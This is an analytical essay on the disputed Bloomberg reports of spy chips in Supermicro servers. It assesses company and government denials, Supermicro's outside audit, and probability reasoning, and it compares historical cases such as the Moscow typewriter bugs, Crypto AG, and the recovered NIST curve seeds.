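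Apple also held an internal inquiry after Bloomberg's reporters first contacted it in October 2017. A senior security engineer at Apple told BuzzFeed News that the inquiry was "endoscopic" and had never seen a chip like the one in the story, but also complained that Apple had received no chip, board or email to work from (Gizmodo, 2018). Fleishman's *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (2018) reports that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said the company had reviewed its hardware as well as its records. By then, however, Apple had not been a Supermicro customer for more than a year, and it did not say how many of the servers were left to inspect. It had sent some of them back, according to a 2017 article in The Information quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018).

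An inquiry like this is a good way to establish whether anyone at Apple found a chip in 2015, because colleagues would remember it and there would be emails, but it is unlikely to detect a chip that everyone had missed.

AWS relied on a different kind of check for Elemental, a security assessment it commissioned from one outside company before the purchase. The report "did not identify any issues with modified chips or hardware". The assessors recommended some improvements, as they do in most such audits, and AWS fixed the critical problems before the deal closed. Steve Schmidt, the AWS security chief who signed the denial, did not name the assessors or say whether they had opened a server. Assessments before an acquisition tend to concentrate on software, accounts and network settings, so the assessors could have truthfully reported no modified chips without opening a server.

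Schmidt also wrote that this was the only outside security report AWS had commissioned and that Bloomberg admitted never having seen it. That is a serious problem for the 2018 story, because one of its two best-placed sources had supposedly read the testers' report. AWS could have gone further by publishing a redacted version of the report, so that readers could see what the assessors had examined and what they found.

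### Denials that turn on a word

Apple had already issued a narrower denial about Supermicro. The Information reported in 2017 that Apple had found a possible security vulnerability in at least one Supermicro server in early 2016. Tau Leng, a Supermicro executive, recalled an email in which Apple blamed downloaded firmware for compromising its development environment. Apple replied that it was "not aware of" any infected firmware on Supermicro servers. In October 2018, Apple suggested that Bloomberg was confusing its story with a "previously-reported 2016 incident", in which Apple had found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a lab.

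A driver is software that lets the operating system control hardware. It is not firmware, so both of Apple's statements can be true. But someone who had read only the first statement would probably have concluded that Apple had found nothing infected.

In its reply to the second Bloomberg report, Supermicro (2021) wrote that no partner or customer had ever contacted it about the alleged investigations. The same reply said that an Intel employee had raised a question "many years ago", which Supermicro could not verify but had acted on as a precaution. Supermicro had also replaced the update site that Bloomberg mentioned with one that used encrypted connections. An employee can raise a question without mentioning an investigation, so the two passages are compatible. Still, the second passage makes the Intel allegation a little more believable, since it confirms that someone at Intel had been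 worried about something.

The clearest example is more recent and does not involve hardware implants. MLex's *Super Micro searched by Taiwan authorities as AI diversion probe widens* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors announced on 29 June 2026 that they had searched 12 locations, including six homes and three companies. They were investigating the alleged illegal resale to China of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. *Taiwan Raids Tech Firms in China AI Chip Smuggling Probe* (2026), a news agency report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, called the searches raids and listed Supermicro's office among the sites.

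Two days later, Matt Thauberger, Supermicro's chief revenue officer, wrote to customers in the *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that the company's Taiwan offices "were not raided by any government authorities". In the same letter, he wrote that the authorities had detained four employees for questioning and that Supermicro had worked with the authorities "to provide access to those employees' desks and electronic devices".

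A raid suggests surprise and force, whereas investigators can carry out a search with the occupant's help. Thauberger's sentence may therefore be true even though Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026) reports that prosecutors searched the company's Asia-Pacific headquarters. The distinction was lost in TechNews' Chinese headline, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案，美超微：台灣辦公室未被搜索* (2026), which reported that Supermicro denied any search of the office, contradicting the prosecutors. TaiwanPlus' *Supermicro Denies Being Target in Taiwan AI Server Probe* included both versions on one page. Morales (2026), in *Supermicro denies that its offices were raided by Taiwanese authorities*, treated the affair as a matter of semantics, though word choice matters more when it could affect a share price.

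The export case is useful here only as practice in reading a denial, because it is not evidence about implants. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged nine people in August, two of them former Supermicro employees. The prosecutors alleged that people had sent servers to buyers who were not allowed to have them, but did not allege that anyone had altered the machines.

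The scope of the 2018 denials depends on the words "found", "malicious" and "chips". A company that had discovered altered BMC firmware could truthfully say it had never found a malicious chip. Apple also ruled out "vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server", which is broad enough to cover firmware. AWS mentioned only modified hardware and malicious chips, so its statement did not rule out altered firmware.

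### Why the companies' denials still carry weight

Apple's denial is some evidence against the allegation, because Apple could more easily have said nothing or very little. A commenter on MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018) wrote that if Apple had found chips, it would "say exactly what they are saying now". If that were right, the denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers could ignore it.

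The companies' denials were detailed, and SecurityWeek thought they stood out from ordinary corporate denials because they were specific and tried to show factual errors. Apple wrote that Topsy, a search company it had bought, used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, and that its voice assistant Siri had never run on Supermicro machines. AWS denied that it had sold its Chinese hardware to a local partner, Sinnet, to get rid of infected servers. It wrote that Sinnet had owned the data centres from the start and that new Chinese rules required the transfer. Former employees could contradict claims like these if they were false, so a company that was lying would normally make fewer of them. But Apple could have the server count right and still be mistaken about what was on the servers.

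Many people wondered whether the government had forbidden the companies to talk. Apple said that it was under no gag order or other confidentiality obligation. iMore also argued that a company under a gag order would say "no comment". A secrecy order does not normally require a company to publish a falsehood, let alone send one to Congress.

Lying would also have been dangerous. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro are listed companies, so regulators and shareholders can sue them over false statements that mislead investors. Rob Joyce, the senior NSA adviser, said the companies would "suffer a world of hurt" if regulators later found they had lied. Apple and Amazon had little reason to run that risk, since the story portrayed them as victims who had caught and reported the problem. Supermicro had a stronger motive to deny the story whether or not it was true, because its shares fell by more than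 40 per cent after publication.

The legal risk makes a deliberate lie less likely, but not an honest mistake. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we have never found any" to "there are none", because the first is true even if the boards contain chips that the company hasn't found. The denials are therefore good evidence that Apple and Amazon did not discover chips in 2015, but much weaker evidence that there were no chips.

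### What the agencies said

The day after publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and ...". A day later the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cited the NCSC and said it had "no reason to doubt the statements from the companies named in the story". Only the DHS wording covered Supermicro. Neither agency claimed to have examined a board, and an agency could use this wording whether it had investigated thoroughly or only read the companies' statements. The NCSC also asked anyone with credible intelligence to get in touch, which suggests that it had little of its own.

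It is also unclear what DHS would have known. Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* (2018) cited several people familiar with FBI counterintelligence inquiries who said that DHS may not be involved in them. Bloomberg was defending its own story, but the point is plausible. Kirstjen Nielsen, who then ran the department, later went slightly further and said DHS had no evidence supporting the article.

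Dan Coats had a wider view because, as Director of National Intelligence, he oversaw the American intelligence agencies. CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018) quotes him as saying, "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted". His statement concerns the evidence and not just the companies' honesty, so it should count for more than the DHS statement. How much more depends on whether anyone had looked for evidence before a reporter asked him about it.

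Joyce, who had also been the White House cybersecurity coordinator, was the most forthcoming. He said his position gave him a pretty good understanding of what the NSA was worried about and working on, and added, "I don't see it". Companies were panicking, he said, and nobody had found anything. Voskuhl reported that Joyce told his audience he had no leads and asked anyone who could hand over a board to come forward. The appeal might have been a bluff to protect a secret investigation, but it would have been an odd one, since it drew attention to the subject. Joyce had a reason to look and people to ask, so his failure to find anything is probably the best official evidence against the 2018 report.

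On the same day, a Senate committee asked Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, about the story. Wray replied that FBI policy is to neither confirm nor deny the existence of an investigation, and that he did not want anyone to infer from his answer that there was one. He added, "Be careful what you read in this context." His refusal is not evidence either way, because he would have refused whether or not there was an investigation. His last remark sounds sceptical, but it is too vague to be strong evidence.

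Supermicro nevertheless counted Wray among its supporters. In December 2018 it thanked him for having "appropriately questioned the truth of the media reports". In 2021 it quoted his warning to be careful without mentioning the policy, and quoted Coats as having "seen no evidence" but left out the second half of his sentence.

The same 2021 statement contains the NSA's reply to the second report. The agency stood by its 2018 comments and said it "cannot confirm" that the newly alleged incident or the government's response to it ever happened. This is weaker than Joyce's "I don't see it", because an official could say it either for lack of any record of the incident or because the law forbids discussing it. Other government agencies declined to comment, according to Data Center Dynamics.

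### What an honest speaker might not know

Intelligence agencies divide secret work into compartments, and an official needs both a security clearance and a specific reason to know about a case to learn of it. Even a very senior official may therefore be unaware of a case. In 2018, the members of Congress who oversee these matters seemed unaware of any case. Senator Ron Johnson, whose committee was questioning Wray, asked why he was finding out from Bloomberg. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said lawmakers were asking the agencies for clarification. Their lack of knowledge could mean that there was no case or that the agencies had not told them about one.

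Robertson and Riley described similar secrecy inside Apple, which had allegedly kept the details "tightly held, even internally". That could explain why a press office knew nothing, but it is a poor explanation for the denials that Apple and AWS issued, because Stathakopoulos and Schmidt ran security at their companies. iMore made much the same point. Colleagues would have had to find spy chips in the servers, report them to the FBI and replace thousands of machines without the executive responsible for security finding out.

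One piece of evidence bears on several compartments. In 2017, after Bloomberg told Apple of an open investigation into Supermicro, Bruce Sewell, then Apple's general counsel, called his counterpart at the FBI, James Baker. According to Sewell, Baker had never heard of the investigation, asked for 24 hours to check, and then called back to say, "Nobody here knows what this story is about." Baker might have been hiding a secret case, but he could have declined to answer, as Wray later did. And if Apple had reported the chips itself, he would have had little reason to hide the case from Apple's top lawyer. The public has only Sewell's account of the call, which weakens it as evidence.

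Supermicro was much less likely to know. Its first response to Bloomberg, which Rayne reproduces, was that it was "not aware of any investigation regarding this topic" and that no government agency had contacted it. If the FBI was secretly monitoring Supermicro workers, as the 2021 report alleged, it is unlikely to have told their employer. Officials also allegedly left many suspect servers running to avoid alerting China. Supermicro was therefore about as likely to hear nothing from investigators if the allegations are true as if they are false.

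Supermicro also argued in 2021 that several of the agencies supposedly investigating it were still using its products. Before October 2018, the need to avoid alerting China would explain this well. That explanation is less convincing for later years, because a magazine had by then made the suspicions public. Continued use is therefore modest evidence against the story, although an agency might have kept the servers on unimportant networks.

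Even Supermicro's own staff had limited knowledge of its boards. Supermicro (2018) listed among its safeguards that no single employee, team or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete board design. This makes tampering harder, but it also means that hardly anyone at the company could vouch for a whole board. A company can be wrong about its own staff too. In March 2026, after American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro over alleged export violations, Liang wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that their schemes had deceived the company's internal compliance team. If his account is right, Supermicro could have sincerely assured the public that it was following the export rules and been wrong.

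### The Nardello audit

Besides denying the story, Supermicro commissioned an outside review in October 2018. In a letter to customers on 11 December, it said the reviewers had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware", but it did not name them. Menn (2018) reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that they were from Nardello & Co, a global investigations firm, citing an unnamed person familiar with the work.

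Supermicro described the boards as "a representative sample". The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, some more recent boards, and boards "purchased by companies referenced in the article". Menn's source described the last group differently, as "versions that were sold to" Apple and Amazon. If Nardello tested only other boards of the same model, rather than the allegedly compromised machines from those companies' data centres, it could have missed a chip added only to particular shipments.

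In its letter, Supermicro did not say how many boards were examined, who chose them, or where they came from. The company wrote that it had carried out the investigation "with the assistance of" the outside firm, so it may have picked the sample itself. An honest selection could still have missed any altered boards, because Supermicro's staff had no way of knowing which ones an intruder might have altered, and even a large sample can miss a small batch.

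The letter described the methods as "thorough examination and a range of functional tests". A functional test checks that a board does what it should, and a board with a well-made implant would still pass. Menn's source added that the firm had also examined software and design files and had found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals. Comparing a board with its design files can reveal a part added at the factory, but not one that was already in the files. This matters because the Pentagon allegation of 2021 put the tampering at the design stage. Neither Supermicro nor Menn's source mentioned X-rays, a trusted board for comparison, or any check of what was inside the chips. Nor did they say whether Nardello employed hardware engineers or brought some in. The reviewers, whom Supermicro called an "investigations firm" in 2018, were described as a "security firm" by 2021.

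Supermicro did not publish the report. Customers could ask for more detail, according to Menn, and the company offered them a short video about its quality checks. When Fortune asked about the audit, Supermicro had no further comment.

Liang and his colleagues wrote that the result "should lay to rest" the accusations. The result is some evidence against the broadest version of the 2018 story. If attackers had put a visible extra chip on a large share of one model's boards, an examiner with a few of those boards and the design files would have had a good chance of spotting it. The audit is much weaker evidence against tampering with small batches, and almost no evidence about what was in the Pentagon's BIOS chips in 2010.

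### What a denial is worth in numbers

A likelihood ratio can show how much a denial should change a reader's belief in a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a claim about a company a 5 per cent chance of being true, and that the company would know whether it is. Suppose also that the company would deny the claim 60 per cent of the time if it were true, and 98 per cent of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true and the company denies 30 of them, while 950 are false and it denies 931. So 30 of the 961 denied claims are true, which means the denial lowers the reader's estimate from 5 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

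| What the reader hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | The 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denial from a speaker who would know | 60% | 98% | 3.1% |
| Five such denials, wrongly treated as independent | 7.8% | 90.4% | 0.5% |
| A denial from a speaker who would not know either way | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| A denial from a speaker who would know and would rarely risk a lie | 20% | 98% | 1.1% |
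| A refusal to deny, from the speaker in the first row | 40% | 2% | 51% |

A long list of denials invites the mistake in the second row. The official statements of October 2018 drew on the companies' statements. The NCSC relied on what AWS and Apple had said, and DHS cited the NCSC. Stathakopoulos then told Congress that both agencies had no reason to doubt Apple, and in December Supermicro thanked Apple, AWS and DHS for their support. Much of the apparent agreement came from Apple and AWS. Similarly, much of the agreement among the reporters' sources may have come from a few briefings. Joyce, Coats and Baker add separate evidence, because each spoke about what his own agency knew.

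The denials also concern different claims. Apple's denial is evidence about whether Apple found chips and has little to do with Elemental, so a reader cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios for Apple's and Amazon's denials and apply the result to the alleged hack as a whole.

Readers expect an innocent company to deny an accusation, so the denial shifts their beliefs only slightly, while a refusal to deny it would shift them a great deal. A company that had found chips would know this and feel strong pressure to deny finding them. Wray's refusal to deny the allegation did not have the same effect, because the FBI refuses whether or not there is a case.

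The fourth row is probably the closest match for the claim that Apple found spy chips in 2015 and reported them to the FBI. Apple would have known, and it issued a detailed denial that could have led to legal action if false. The third row is a closer match for the claim that somebody slipped altered boards into Apple's data centres without Apple noticing. The denial barely changes the figure in that case, though Apple's traffic monitoring should push it somewhat below 5 per cent.

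## How have other secret alterations been proved or ruled out?

Some disputes over secretly altered equipment have ended because new evidence emerged, not because one side's statements persuaded the other. In a 1984 case, American technicians found the altered machines. In the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, journalists obtained the spies' own written histories. In October 2026, researchers mostly dispelled a long-standing suspicion about American cryptographic standards by working out where some unexplained numbers had come from, using a calculation anyone could repeat. In each of the last two cases, a well-placed insider had given a false account, one deliberately and the other apparently because of a faulty memory.

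### The typewriters in Moscow

Project GUNMAN, the NSA's search for Soviet bugs in equipment from the US embassy in Moscow, began with a tip. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history written for the NSA, the agency learned in August 1983 that a friendly government had found a bug at its own embassy. The Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher machines, identifies the ally as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter in Moscow.

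The NSA's analysts could examine the bug themselves instead of relying on the ally's account. Its parts could only have come from a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets had made more than one. They also concluded that searchers who took equipment apart and looked inside would normally find nothing unless they were extremely well trained.

President Reagan approved the NSA's plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment in February 1984. Staff took apart and X-rayed every replacement machine before it left, so that they could check it for changes later. They packed the machines in bags that the Soviets could not copy, closed the crates' wrapping with microscopically marked staples, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when a door opened. These steps gave the new equipment a good chain of custody, meaning a record of who held an item, when,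 and what they did to it. Staff then swapped the equipment, telling most embassy employees it was an upgrade, and sent about 11 tons of the old equipment back to the agency's headquarters in Maryland.

The old equipment had no such history. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams the NSA obtained often did not match what the manufacturers had delivered, so a difference from the diagrams was not enough to prove tampering. FitzPatrick warned of the same problem with outdated schematics for server boards.

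About 25 people inspected the returned equipment by eye, X-rayed it and compared the images with known standards for each item. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw unexpected circuits near the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether this was a bug, because some typewriters had a memory that could account for additional circuits. They decided it probably was a bug, because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar running the length of the machine.

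The engineers then took bugged and clean typewriters apart side by side. The bugged ones had an extra screw and spring lug, a modified switch, and altered versions of the latches that turn and tilt the printing ball. Those latches move in a different pattern for each character. The Soviets had put strong magnets in the latch tips, and sensors in the bar picked up the movement. The bar's electronics stored up to eight characters and sent them out in a short burst of radio. This ruled out an innocent explanation, because a typewriter has no use for a hidden transmitter that reports keystrokes.

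The first shipment included 44 typewriters, and six of them had bugs. People trained by the NSA found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16. The earliest of these had been shipped to Moscow in October 1976, so the bugging went unnoticed for about eight years. An examiner who chose five of the first 44 typewriters at random would have had a 46 per cent chance of picking only clean ones.

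An inspection had missed the bugs. In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters at the embassy, but only the motor and parts of the power supply, where he assumed any alteration would be. At that time the bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. He could have truthfully reported that he had X-rayed the typewriters and found nothing. A reader would have needed to know which parts he had X-rayed, just as readers of Amazon's denial would need to know whether its assessors had opened a server.

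There had been other clues. In 1978, inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney and never worked out what it was for. The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW* of *The Spy in Moscow Station* recounts that an investigator named Gandy also recorded short radio bursts whose source he could not find. These were good reasons to suspect that something in the building was transmitting, but they did not show that it was a typewriter, and years passed before anyone made the connection.

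Finding the bugs left open how much damage they had done and the question of attribution, meaning who was responsible for the alteration. The State Department routinely destroyed records after two years, so the FBI could not establish where in the buildings the typewriters had stood or who had used them, which makes the damage hard to estimate. Maneki writes that Soviet intelligence "most likely" installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. That would be interdiction, but the conclusion rests on opportunity and motive, since nobody saw it happen.

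The public first heard of the affair in March 1985, when CBS, citing unnamed sources, reported that Soviet agents had bugged about a dozen typewriters for at least a year. CBS was right about the bugging but slightly understated the number of typewriters and greatly understated how long it had lasted. Magazines then published wrong explanations of how the bugs worked. *Discover*, for example, published an expert's theory that a microphone in the room timed the sounds of the printing ball. An engineer could have refuted that theory even though the typewriters were bugged. Similarly, the technical objections to Bloomberg's account may refute its description of the implants without showing that there were none.

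More evidence followed CBS's story. The State Department set up a new security bureau that November, and Congress provided $35 million for embassy security the following year. The NSA later published its history of the case and displayed the metal bar in its museum. The NSA was hardly neutral, because the discovery greatly improved its reputation, but people from other agencies whom it had trained also found more bugs themselves.

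### The leaked interdiction documents

Documents can prove that a programme of tampering existed even if nobody produces an altered machine. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA account of interdiction, leaked by Edward Snowden. In it, NSA staff described intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing implants and sending the packages on. Photographs showed them opening a box.

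This was much stronger evidence than a briefing about what an enemy might do, because the staff were describing their own work to colleagues. It showed that interdiction was an established practice, not just a proposed technique. The owner of a particular router still could not learn from it whether that router had been altered. It also did not implicate the manufacturer, since the NSA had intercepted the equipment after it left the factory.

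The documents support the general claim that a capable intelligence agency will tamper with network equipment when it can, but they have little bearing on whether a Chinese army unit put chips on Supermicro boards in a factory.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG's customers had the altered machines for decades and still could not prove what was wrong with them. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence, the BND, secretly owned it. Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported the story in *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (2020), which the Daily Herald also published as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

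The agencies did not need to add a part to Crypto AG's cipher machines because the weakness was in the design. A cipher machine hides a message by mixing it with a stream of characters that should look random. An NSA analyst realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless stream while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. From 1967, the NSA designed the inner workings of a Crypto AG model. Friendly governments got secure machines and most other customers got weak ones. A customer who compared a weak machine with its official design would have found no difference.

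Two of the company's own engineers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, tested several devices and became convinced that they could break the code by comparing 100 characters of a coded message with the original. They could show that the machines were weak, but not that anyone had weakened them on purpose, because a careless designer can also produce a weak cipher. According to the German history that Miller obtained, the agencies wanted flaws that ordinary statistical tests would not detect and that could be "easily masked as implementation or human errors" if found.

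The company's assurances were also effective. In 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its communications during the Falklands War. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who secretly worked with the intelligence agencies. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main Crypto product was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company. In 1994, after a former salesman had made his suspicions public, the chief executive, Michael Grupe, went on Swiss television and disputed charges he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance was credible and "may have saved the program".

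Grupe knew the truth and denied it anyway. He probably ran less risk than Apple's executives did in 2018, because a Liechtenstein law firm had hidden his company's ownership and very few people could contradict him. His denial doesn't show that Apple lied, but it shows that a confident denial from someone in a position to know cannot settle a case.

Continued use of the machines was also poor evidence that they had not been altered. Andreas Linde, who bought the company's international business in 2018, told Miller that its contracts with foreign governments had reassured him because he assumed those governments had tested the products. Iran had held the salesman for nine months on suspicion, yet resumed buying almost as soon as the affair was over. Supermicro's argument that government agencies still use its servers has the same weakness, because customers may never have inspected them properly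 or may have found it too much trouble to switch.

Swiss officials gave honest answers without knowing the facts. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. It found that the country's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without finding out who owned it. The defence minister testified that the intelligence service had not informed him, and it had not informed the delegation either. A minister who said in 1995 that he had seen no evidence would have been telling the truth, even though the intelligence service had that evidence.

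A 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008 settled the matter. Miller and his colleagues could read everything, but their source let them publish only excerpts, which left room for doubt. Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) questioned whether the CIA document was genuine, citing its odd English title and a passage that confused "ensure" with "insure".

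These were weak arguments, since CIA historians can make mistakes in English too, but it was reasonable to raise them when outsiders could not see the whole document. The Swiss delegation (GPDel) obtained a full copy from the Swiss intelligence service, which also supplied additional information, and concluded that there was no doubt about its authenticity. The delegation found that many passages about Switzerland were imprecise and some details were demonstrably false. It attributed this to American writers who knew little about the country, and still accepted the main account.

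The delegation also had the Swiss services' own operational files and interviewed 32 current and former officials, so its findings did not depend on one leak. The Swiss had learned the company's secret in the 1990s, before the CIA wrote its history. Older evidence comes from the papers of the American codebreaker William Friedman. The National Security Archive (2020) describes documents from this collection that show how closely he had worked with Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, before the sale. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* notes that the NSA had released part of the collection in 2014, so heavily redacted that much of the arrangement remained unclear. Readers can tell that these records have at least partly separate origins, but they cannot tell whether Bloomberg's 17 unnamed sources do.

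By May 2021 the Swiss government (Federal Council, 2021) was describing the secret ownership and the weak machines as established facts. The two histories do not establish when the CIA's involvement ended, and Miller's date of 2018 comes from current and former officials. The histories also largely leave out what the United States learned about atrocities by reading the customers' messages. Swiss intelligence destroyed some of its files, including correspondence with foreign partners as late as 2014, so part of the record is probably permanently lost.

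A former customer also can't learn from the histories whether a particular machine was weak, so someone would still have to test it. Caflisch once designed an algorithm so strong that it worried the NSA, and it went into 50 machines before executives noticed and sold them to banks.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

The remaining case ended with the suspicion mostly ruled out. It concerns a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The method uses elliptic curves, equations whose points can be combined in ways that are easy to calculate and extremely hard to undo. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of recommended curves generated from numbers, called seeds, that the NSA had supplied. The NSA did not explain how it had chosen the seeds, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

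A hash function scrambles each seed into another number, which determines one of the curve's coefficients. Since nobody can run the function backwards, the NSA could not have picked a coefficient and worked out the seed for it. But it could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about, then published that seed as though it were random.

There were grounds to suspect the NIST curves. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA had put a back door into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Most specialists still trusted the curves. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers then failed to find for more than 15 years. Their argument from silence was reasonable, but it couldn't rule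 out a weakness that outsiders were slow to discover.

The best available testimony came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee associated with the seeds. He reportedly generated them by hashing a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgot the exact wording. He died in early 2023. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward to anyone who could recover the sentences.

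An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary 1990s random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock, and not from sentences. Filippo Valsorda explains the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The program feeds the generator the time, counted in seconds since 1970, and the generator produces a stream of bytes. The program then tries each group of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects it if the resulting curve is unsuitable.

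Valsorda checked Anthropic's account by writing his own version of the program in Go, which produced the published seeds. For example, if it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves. Starting times in 1997 and 1998 produce the other seeds.

A match like this is practically impossible by chance. A 20-byte seed can take about 1.5 × 10^48 values. A search through every second of two years, with 10,000 candidates for each, covers only about 6 × 10^11 of them. The probability of hitting one particular seed by accident is therefore about 4 in 10^37, and the program reproduced several. This is far stronger evidence of how the NSA generated the seeds than any testimony could be.

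The discovery doesn't rule out a back door, because the NSA could still have chosen a convenient starting time, but it greatly limits the choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously allows the NSA a choice among the first 16 suitable candidates for each second, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described an attack that would have exploited 70 bits, roughly a trillion times as many options. If only one curve in 2^70 had the secret weakness, the chance of finding one among a billion candidates would be about one in a trillion.

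Even if the NSA had also chosen among a thousand generators, that would have added only 10 bits, leaving the total 30 bits short.

About half of the seeds that the procedure accepts do not appear in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the NSA skipped them. His allowance of 16 candidates is meant to cover this. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, lists other gaps, including one seed for a different family of curves and most of the curves' starting points. The result rules out a particular way of planting a weakness, but it does not prove that elliptic curves are free of undiscovered weaknesses.

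### How the Supermicro record compares

In each of these cases, someone other than the original finder could check the decisive evidence or had independent access to the facts. Other agencies' inspectors found bugged typewriters, the Swiss delegation had its own copy of the CIA history, and Valsorda wrote his own program. Nobody has done this for the Supermicro allegations, and the public has no altered board, investigator's report or malicious file.

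Some of the missing evidence may exist. Bloomberg's sources described a report by Amazon's outside testers, a later Amazon report with photographs and X-rays, and a presentation at Intel. The case would begin to resemble Crypto AG if one of these were published, someone else with a copy confirmed it was genuine, and it recorded an examination and not just a warning.

The allegations about the Pentagon and Intel resemble the case of the seeds because they concern stored code, and a copy of a file is as good as the original for most kinds of analysis. If Intel still has the ZIP file from 2014 and published it, any competent laboratory could study what it does and check other laboratories' work. Laboratories would still need logs or a digital signature to show that the file came from Supermicro's update site. To examine an added chip, outsiders would need the physical board.

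GUNMAN lends some support to the idea that a few altered machines can stay hidden for years. The sixteen altered typewriters are closer in scale to the "small batches" in Bloomberg's second report than to the nearly 30 companies in its first. But the NSA had examined a real Soviet bug before it started looking, while the companies that the FBI reportedly warned about Supermicro had only a description to work from.

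The time that has passed is weak evidence either way. The typewriter bugs lasted about eight years, the origin of the seeds remained unknown for 29, and the purchase of Crypto AG was exposed half a century later. Bloomberg's first report is only eight years old. But these cases are well known because somebody solved them. A false rumour about an implant usually leaves nothing to discover, so it can stay unresolved indefinitely and never appear in a list like this one.

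The seeds are an exception because the suspicion concerned a few fixed numbers that anyone could look up. Nobody outside the alleged investigations knows which boards Bloomberg's sources meant, or how many there were.

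## What would an examination of a suspect board have to show?

A Supermicro board from 2015 with a part the size of a grain of rice that nobody could explain would be the best public evidence yet for the 2018 report, but it would not prove the report right. The part might be a late design change, or the person presenting the board might have soldered it on recently. To prove the whole allegation, examiners would have to make six findings, each with its own kind of evidence. Several of these depend on comparing the suspect board with a reference board, which is one known to match the design.

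| Finding | Evidence that would support it | What might be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| The part is absent from the design | The maker's design files and reference boards of the same revision | The examiners had out-of-date drawings |
| It is not a harmless revision, substitute or repair | The maker's change notices, purchasing records and repair logs | The factory ran out of one component and used another |
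| It can do what the accuser alleges | A demonstration on the board itself | The part is passive, or does something else |
| It was there before the accuser held the board | Chain of custody, or dated photographs and X-rays | The accuser or an earlier owner added it |
| It appears on other boards | The same part on boards from unconnected owners | Somebody altered a single board |
| A particular actor placed it | Factory or shipping records, witnesses, or the internet addresses it contacts | Somebody else placed it |

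### How findings come apart

Trammell Hudson's implant was not part of the board's design and could make the BMC run his code, but Hudson had attached it himself. If he had mailed the board anonymously to a newspaper, a good engineer could have correctly identified a malicious device and still been wrong about how it got there. Now that researchers have shown how to build such implants, a working one alone is very weak evidence of who put it there or when.

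The component that Sophia D'Antoine found on a test pad is an example of the reverse. Nobody doubted that it was on the board when she got it, but it was an inductor and couldn't have worked as an implant.

Crypto AG's machines matched their design, but the intelligence agencies' own histories show who had weakened them. In Moscow, the examiners proved the tampering but could only infer who was responsible.

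To show that somebody tampered with one particular board, examiners need only the first four of the six findings in the table. Showing a campaign against many companies also requires evidence from other boards, and showing that a unit of the People's Liberation Army was responsible requires attribution. Each added finding lowers confidence in the whole claim. If examiners were 90 per cent sure of each finding, given the ones above it, they would be about 66 per cent sure of tampering (0.9 to the power of 4) and only 53 per cent sure of the full allegation (0.9 to the power of 6).

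Other boards can help show whether the allegation is true and where the tampering happened, as well as how far it went. If the same chip turned up on boards belonging to three companies that had never dealt with the accuser, it would hardly matter that the accuser's own board had a poor chain of custody. If those boards had also travelled to their owners by different routes, the obvious explanation would be seeding at the factory rather than interdiction in transit.

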